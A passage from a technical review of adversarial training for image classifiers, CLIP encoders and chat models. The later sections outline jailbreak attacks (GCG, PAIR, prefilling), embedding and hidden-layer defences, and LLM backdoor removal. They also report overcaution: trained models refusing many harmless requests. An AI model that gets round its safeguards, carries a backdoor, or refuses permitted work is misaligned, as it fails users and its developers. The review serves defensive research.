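A diffusion model trained on 50,000 images can supply useful new ones, possibly because it learns regularities that adversarial training alone does not extract from the same images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this explanation by using the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. Training the classifier to align its own representations with the diffusion model's consistently improved adversarial training.

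Information from outside the training set makes a bigger difference on harder datasets. For Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a diffusion model trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet, clean accuracy reached 65.2% and robust accuracy 31.3%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, describe the gains from earlier attempts on ImageNet as limited. They observed that oscillating loss during training led to overfitting, which they tried to reduce.

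### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this growth could continue. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

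where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. Better images reduce both B and E.

The fit implies that, with good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 70-layer network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* was too large for its data. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it was almost a percentage point more robust, at 71.6%. They trained their largest network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack, so its natural error was 6.3% and its boundary error was 20.0%. Both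 errors are less than half those of Mądry and colleagues' network.

In a copy of RobustBench from April 2026, this network still led the CIFAR-10 ranking. Another entry, which adds a filtering step to the same network, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack reduced that to 73.1%. The CIFAR-100 leader was the 70-layer network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, with 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. The two leading results date from 2024 and 2023, so progress on these rankings had slowed.

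The fitted formula suggests that progress will be slow. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. This extrapolation is fragile because, over nine orders of magnitude, a small error in the fitted exponents produces a large error in the prediction. A better architecture or training method would also change the formula's constants.

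### How people do on the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the images themselves could explain the predicted ceiling. AutoAttack had produced 2,629 images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team classified these images and then the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images. If they also recognised every image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

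The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. Others showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

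This weakens the argument from separated classes. If a change of 8/255 can make a horse look like something else to a person, a classifier that still answers "horse" must ignore evidence that people rely on. Part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy would then come from the perturbation budget, and more data would not remove it. However, three researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them without any attack. The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck, since the attack targeted the network and not the people.

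### How much of the cost remains

More training data has removed most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, an adversarially trained wide 28-layer network was about ten points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of the same design. With 20 million generated images and longer training, the gap was a little over two points. The true gap may be wider, because the ordinary network was not trained on the extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly 100%.

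With data and architecture fixed, the trade-off remains but is small. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports results for several values of β with a million generated images. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 1.0. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points and did not improve robust accuracy.

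Combining networks can also recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of a robust 70-layer network and a second classifier. On CIFAR-100, it reached 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the leading single network's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Since adding a second classifier can largely remove the drop in clean accuracy, the drop can't be entirely inherent in the data.

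The evidence suggests that most of the accuracy loss early researchers saw came from too little data and training. A small conflict between accuracy and robustness remains at any given scale, and the human test suggests that some of it comes from the perturbation budget itself.

### Similarity to the test images

Generated images may also inflate the scores. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated images have features much more similar to those of the CIFAR-style test images behind such rankings than the original training images do. The test images with the closest matches benefited most from the generated data. Training on only a small share of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give robustness comparable to using all of them. Pan and colleagues conclude that networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the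 test images, which inflates their robust accuracy.

The similarity between generated images and test images is evidence of a problem only if it exceeds what a large sample would produce by chance. CIFAR-10 has five training images for every test image, while a collection of 50 million generated images has 5,000. The closest of 5,000 will usually be closer than the closest of five, even if the generator was not trained on the test set. The diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* was trained only on the training images. On this view, more data helps because it provides examples near every new image.

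The experiment with the most similar 1% is harder to interpret because choosing those images requires the test set, which gives the network information about the test. The experiment shows that a small part of the data can account for the score, but not that the full collection would help less on other images. If the same networks showed smaller gains on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, the objection would be right.

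Pan and Yao, who both worked on *Rethinking RobustBench*, repeat the objection in *FastAT Benchmark*. The effect, whatever its size, could inflate clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy, so it could also distort estimates of how much of the trade-off more data has removed.

### What the records mean for cheap training

The record networks used multi-step attacks in training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained against ten steps of PGD, following the recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and describe ten steps as common practice. RobustBench labels only three CIFAR-10 entries as fast adversarial training: YOPO, single-step training from a random start, and a network by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. All three date from 2019 or 2020 and have robust accuracy below 45%.

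This doesn't show that many steps are necessary, because the record networks also had far more data, weights and training time. Data alone can matter more than the attack used in training. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images has 58.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench, while the best 18-layer network in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained against PGD without generated images, has 50.5%.

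Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each update takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. With one attack step, the factor would still be about three, because TRADES has to process both the clean and the attacked images. By their formula for training computation, the record network took roughly seven times as much as their smaller one and gained 2.1 points. At that rate, using the threefold saving from a single-step attack to scale up training would add about 1.3 points. Single-step training would then do better overall if it lost less than that from using the weaker attack.

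The benchmark's half-point gap between PGD training and the best single-step methods is encouraging, but it comes from small networks and short runs. Training the record network took about 240,000 weight updates, six times as many as training the networks in *FastAT Benchmark*. A run that long gives a single-step method many more opportunities to collapse, and a late failure would waste far more computation than one on an 18-layer network.

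## Cheap adversarial training in large vision and language models

The number of attack steps matters most for large models, because a single training run already takes a lot of compute. CLIP, which links images to text, trained on 400 million captioned images for 32 epochs, or 12.8 billion single-image passes. A ten-step attack at every update would have raised that to about 141 billion. Researchers therefore either limit the attack to a few steps or fine-tune a pretrained model so briefly that even a long attack adds little compute. Attacks on language models usually search over text, which takes far more compute than perturbing an image, so faster methods for these models mostly work by avoiding that search.

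### Few-step training on ImageNet

Adversarial training on ImageNet normally uses only a few attack steps, so the dispute over whether to use one step or ten hardly arises. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier robust networks, all trained with two or three attack steps. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 48.9% to 59.6% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. That budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, which probably helps short attacks.

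Their own method, AdvXL, devotes even less computation to the attack for most of training. It uses vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches, so a smaller image takes less computation. In the first stage, the network trains for 200 epochs against a single-step attack, on images 112 pixels wide, which have a quarter as many patches as the usual 224-pixel ones. The second stage lasts 20 epochs and uses full-size images and three attack steps. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a mid-sized network when Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps.

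| Steps, first stage | Steps, second stage | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8 | 52.5 |

Extra steps in the first stage did not improve robustness and somewhat lowered clean accuracy. Using a single step throughout lowered robust accuracy by about two points and raised clean accuracy by two. The second stage was essential. Without it, the network had only 39.3% robust accuracy, and a longer first stage did much worse than two stages with the same total computation. Li and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, where a few final epochs of PGD training made up for an initial stage that used less computation. However, these scores were measured with PGD, which can overstate the robustness of networks trained with single-step attacks.

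Wang and colleagues used the computation they saved to train larger networks on more images. Most of these images came from the web and had captions instead of class labels, so the attack tried to make each image match a wrong caption from its batch. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, as they had on CIFAR-10. The largest network, with a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best network, but needed about 12 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have increased the computation by a further factor of 20.

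The reduction in compute came more from small images than from weak attacks. The record-setting network processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, a size that gives about a seventh as many patches per image as 224 pixels. Its first training stage used two attack steps instead of one, so the result is good evidence for few-step training but not for single-step training.

### Fine-tuning CLIP without labels

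CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular classes. Other systems reuse the image encoder, such as LLaVA, which passes the encoder's output to a language model that answers questions about images. A robust encoder could therefore protect many of the systems that use it.

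TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) fine-tunes the encoder by ordinary adversarial training, with ImageNet's class names as the labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues argue in *Robust CLIP* (2024) that this distorts the embeddings of everything outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, while systems like LLaVA use its length too.

Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. If φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ is the one in training, the objective is

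min over φ of Σᵢ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², with z within the budget around xᵢ.

The attack moves the perturbed image's embedding as far as it can from the clean image's original embedding, and training pulls it back. Leaving the image unchanged is also an allowed perturbation, so a low loss keeps clean embeddings close to their original values too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this limits the effect of fine-tuning on classification. If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any text embedding changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10, or 0.1.

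FARE resembles feature scattering in that its attack moves features without using the label and, at the start of training, needs random noise to get going. But it differs in several ways:

- FARE matches each image only to itself, while feature scattering matches whole batches by optimal transport.
- Its reference point comes from a frozen network and does not move during training.
- It measures squared distance, which depends on the length of the embedding as well as its direction.
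- Training minimises the same quantity that the attack maximises. FARE is therefore a true min-max problem, and its weight updates have the justification from Danskin's theorem that feature scattering lacks.

FARE therefore lacks the optimal transport matching that supplied nearly all of feature scattering's reported gain. Its advantage comes instead from the original CLIP embeddings, which are worth preserving and serve as a reference that a network trained from scratch lacks.

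Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps but trained for only two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 28 million single-image passes, or 0.2% of CLIP's original training. A single-step attack would have cut this computation by four-fifths, but the total was already very small. They also suspected that short fine-tuning needs a stronger attack than long training does. Their version of TeCoA, trained with ten steps for two epochs, had 53.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 1/255, while Mao and colleagues' network, trained with two steps for ten epochs, had 35.8%. Other settings also differed, so the number of steps may explain only part of the gap.

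The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over 13 datasets, under two of the attacks in AutoAttack. Each method's name is followed by the budget used in training.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
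| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main benefit is therefore clean accuracy, which was seven points higher than TeCoA's at both training budgets. At 4/255 the two were about equally robust.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the encoders into LLaVA and tried to force it to output a chosen sentence, such as false financial advice. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on every image at 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even after 10,000 steps. At 2/255, the attack on the original encoder succeeded 59% of the time with only 500 steps, compared with 100% with 10,000.

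### Robust training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) retested both fine-tuning methods and found larger losses in clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers often misclassify. The original CLIP scored 70.8%, while FARE and TeCoA, both trained at 4/255, scored 23.7% and 19.8%. On ImageNet itself, FARE had lost less than five points. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet, which would affect even a method that ignores the labels.

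They instead trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start of its image training. As in AdvXL, the images grew from 112 to 336 pixels and the attack from two steps to four. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. The table compares the accuracy of ΔCLIP and FARE in per cent, with an attack budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
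|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.8 | 74.8 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 43.9 | 63.3 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 63.8 | 91.7 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 18.2 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP was far more robust on every dataset here except EuroSAT. But it also had a larger network, larger images and a different, much bigger training set, so the gap can't all come from starting adversarial training early. Another experiment does support an early start. When the same group trained LLaVA itself against image attacks, the version with an ordinary CLIP encoder failed completely, while the version with ΔCLIP became more robust.

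Few-step training now looks like the better choice for anyone with the resources to train from scratch. FARE remains useful to those without them, because they can swap its encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings language back into fine-tuning by using higher-quality text as guidance, and reports better zero-shot robustness.

### Why attacks on text are expensive

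The usual threat to a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs an attack that finds such prompts. This is difficult because a token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit, can only be swapped for another token, whereas a pixel can change by a small amount in the direction of the gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may add 20 has about 10⁹⁰ combinations to choose from.

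Attacks such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) use the gradient to suggest token replacements, but must then run the model on hundreds of candidates to see which work. R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains against GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that even five GCG steps on one prompt take 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

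Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD-style steps work on them as they do on pixels. The attack can move each token's embedding by up to a small fraction of the average embedding length, for example 5% for Mistral-7B, which has seven billion weights. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, but that doesn't matter during training.

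Their first method, CAT, uses harmful requests x, each paired with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Leaving out constant weights, training minimises

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′),

where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The perturbation δ is the one that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely. The first two terms make the refusal more likely under attack and the harmful answer less likely. The third term trains the model on ordinary conversations (x′, y′), because without it the model may learn to refuse everything. The attack and the second term oppose each other directly, as in a min-max problem. The first term reuses the same perturbation, although a different one might do more to suppress the refusal.

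Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures the factor by which training has raised the odds of the refusal compared with the original model. If h is the natural logarithm of that factor, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With the usual β of 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds have risen about 7.4-fold. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which discourages blanket refusal.

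Xhonneux and colleagues report that their training needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, which took about 553,000 passes in total, compared with 166 million for R2D2. CAPO attacked about 23,000 prompts instead of 64,000, a factor of 2.8, and used about 108 times fewer passes per prompt. CAT took 234,000 passes, roughly 700 times fewer than R2D2.

### Attack success and refusals

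The table shows how the models changed. The GCG and PAIR columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10, and the next column gives the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | GCG | PAIR |
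|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | original | 8.1 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 7.4 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 7.5 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2B | original | 5.8 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 4.6 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 4.6 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | original | 6.7 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 5.8 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

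Both methods greatly reduced GCG's success, but every model lost some conversational quality. CAT made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of harmless requests. The model that Mazeika and colleagues trained with R2D2 did worse, answering only 42.5% of such requests.

Standard tests can miss such refusals because they often leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues restored that formatting and gave several models 5,700 multiple-choice knowledge questions. R2D2's model refused 308, a model of the same type trained with CAT refused 217, and the original model refused none. The R2D2 model also rejected requests phrased as commands but accepted polite versions, whether or not the requests were harmful, so it had partly learned to recognise the style of its training data.

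Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with a single-step attack. This one-step version of CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but lost slightly more accuracy on knowledge tests. By their formula, it needs a quarter as many passes in total. Training with no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the perturbation is necessary, though it may not need to be precise. The experiment used only 40 requests and one small model, so it can't show whether one-step training ever collapses as it does in image classifiers.

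### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reason that hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so training there may remove a harmful capability instead of just hiding it. If f turns the prompt x into hidden values and g turns those into an answer, the two sides of the problem are

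attack: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

training: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where ŷ is again the harmful answer and y the refusal. PGD finds the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

They combined this with embedding attacks and compared it with plain refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but uses no attacks during training. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, and its middle columns show the percentage of attempts in which each attack succeeded. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge. A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the model's answer for it.

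| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | MMLU | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 63.8 | none |
| Refusal training | 3.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 63.9 | 1 |
| With embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 9 |

Training with the attacks clearly improved protection, especially against PAIR, to which plain refusal training had made the model slightly more vulnerable. The model lost little usefulness. MMLU fell by 2.5 points, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The table doesn't show how much attacking the hidden layers contributed, because it has no row for embedding attacks alone. In a separate test on Llama-2, adding hidden-layer attacks to embedding attacks gave the best average robustness.

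R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training on the same scale, or about 730 times as much as the combined method. However, it took only about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined method. Pass counts don't reflect how many passes a GPU can run in parallel, so they greatly overstate the reduction in GPU time.

The reported attack success rates are also uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" were mistakes by the automatic grader, which would make the models more robust than the table suggests, but they still found jailbreaks manually. The results for embedding and hidden-layer training come mainly from the groups that developed these methods, and the models tested had at most eight billion weights. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still treats embedding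 perturbations as the practical way to avoid the computation needed to search for jailbreaks.

### Protection against other kinds of perturbation

An attacker can ignore the limit used in training. AdvXL's record network was trained only against small changes to every pixel value (an ℓ∞ limit), but Wang and colleagues also tested it under ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. An ℓ2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and an ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of all the changes. Their ℓ1 limit of 75 would let an attacker turn 25 black pixels white. The network scored 71.0% under the ℓ∞ attack, 70.4% under ℓ2 and only 46.7% under ℓ1. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores were both at least 12 points above the previous best for networks trained in the same way.

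Image size affects these figures. One earlier network scored 22.2% under the ℓ1 attack with 224-pixel images and 33.8% with 320-pixel ones, while its ℓ∞ score rose by less than two points. The ℓ1 attack has a fixed total budget, which covers a smaller share of a larger image, so the attack is relatively weaker. Architecture matters too. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that replacing a network's first layer with several small convolutions improved robustness to unseen kinds of attack even more than to the kind used in training.

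Protection also weakens as the perturbation budget grows. *Double Visual Defense* found that attacks meant to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence never succeeded against the FARE encoder at 4/255 but succeeded 65% of the time at 16/255. They succeeded only 3.3% of the time against the most robust version of LLaVA in that comparison, though it had trained at 8/255, twice FARE's budget. Schlarmann and colleagues had reported better results for FARE at 16/255 against images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. These images raised the number of harmful answers from 13 to 15 out of 40 with FARE, and from 12 to 24 with the original encoder, but they warned that this attack might be too weak to give a reliable estimate. A robust image encoder also doesn't prevent harmful requests from succeeding with an unaltered image, as 13 of the 40 did with FARE.

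For language models, every jailbreak is a kind of perturbation not used in training. An embedding attack keeps the same tokens and shifts each one slightly, whereas GCG adds new tokens and PAIR rewrites the whole request. Both can produce prompts outside the training budget, so the min-max formula does not guarantee robustness against them. The weak results against PAIR on Mistral-7B and on the CAT version of Phi-3-mini fit this explanation. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies they compared only four models. They also found that embedding attacks with no size limit still broke every model they trained.

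A backdoor in a language model is hard to remove without knowing its trigger, and in one earlier experiment ordinary adversarial training even strengthened a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing the hidden layers made fine-tuning better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown, presumably because the attack can produce the trigger's internal effect without finding the words that cause it.
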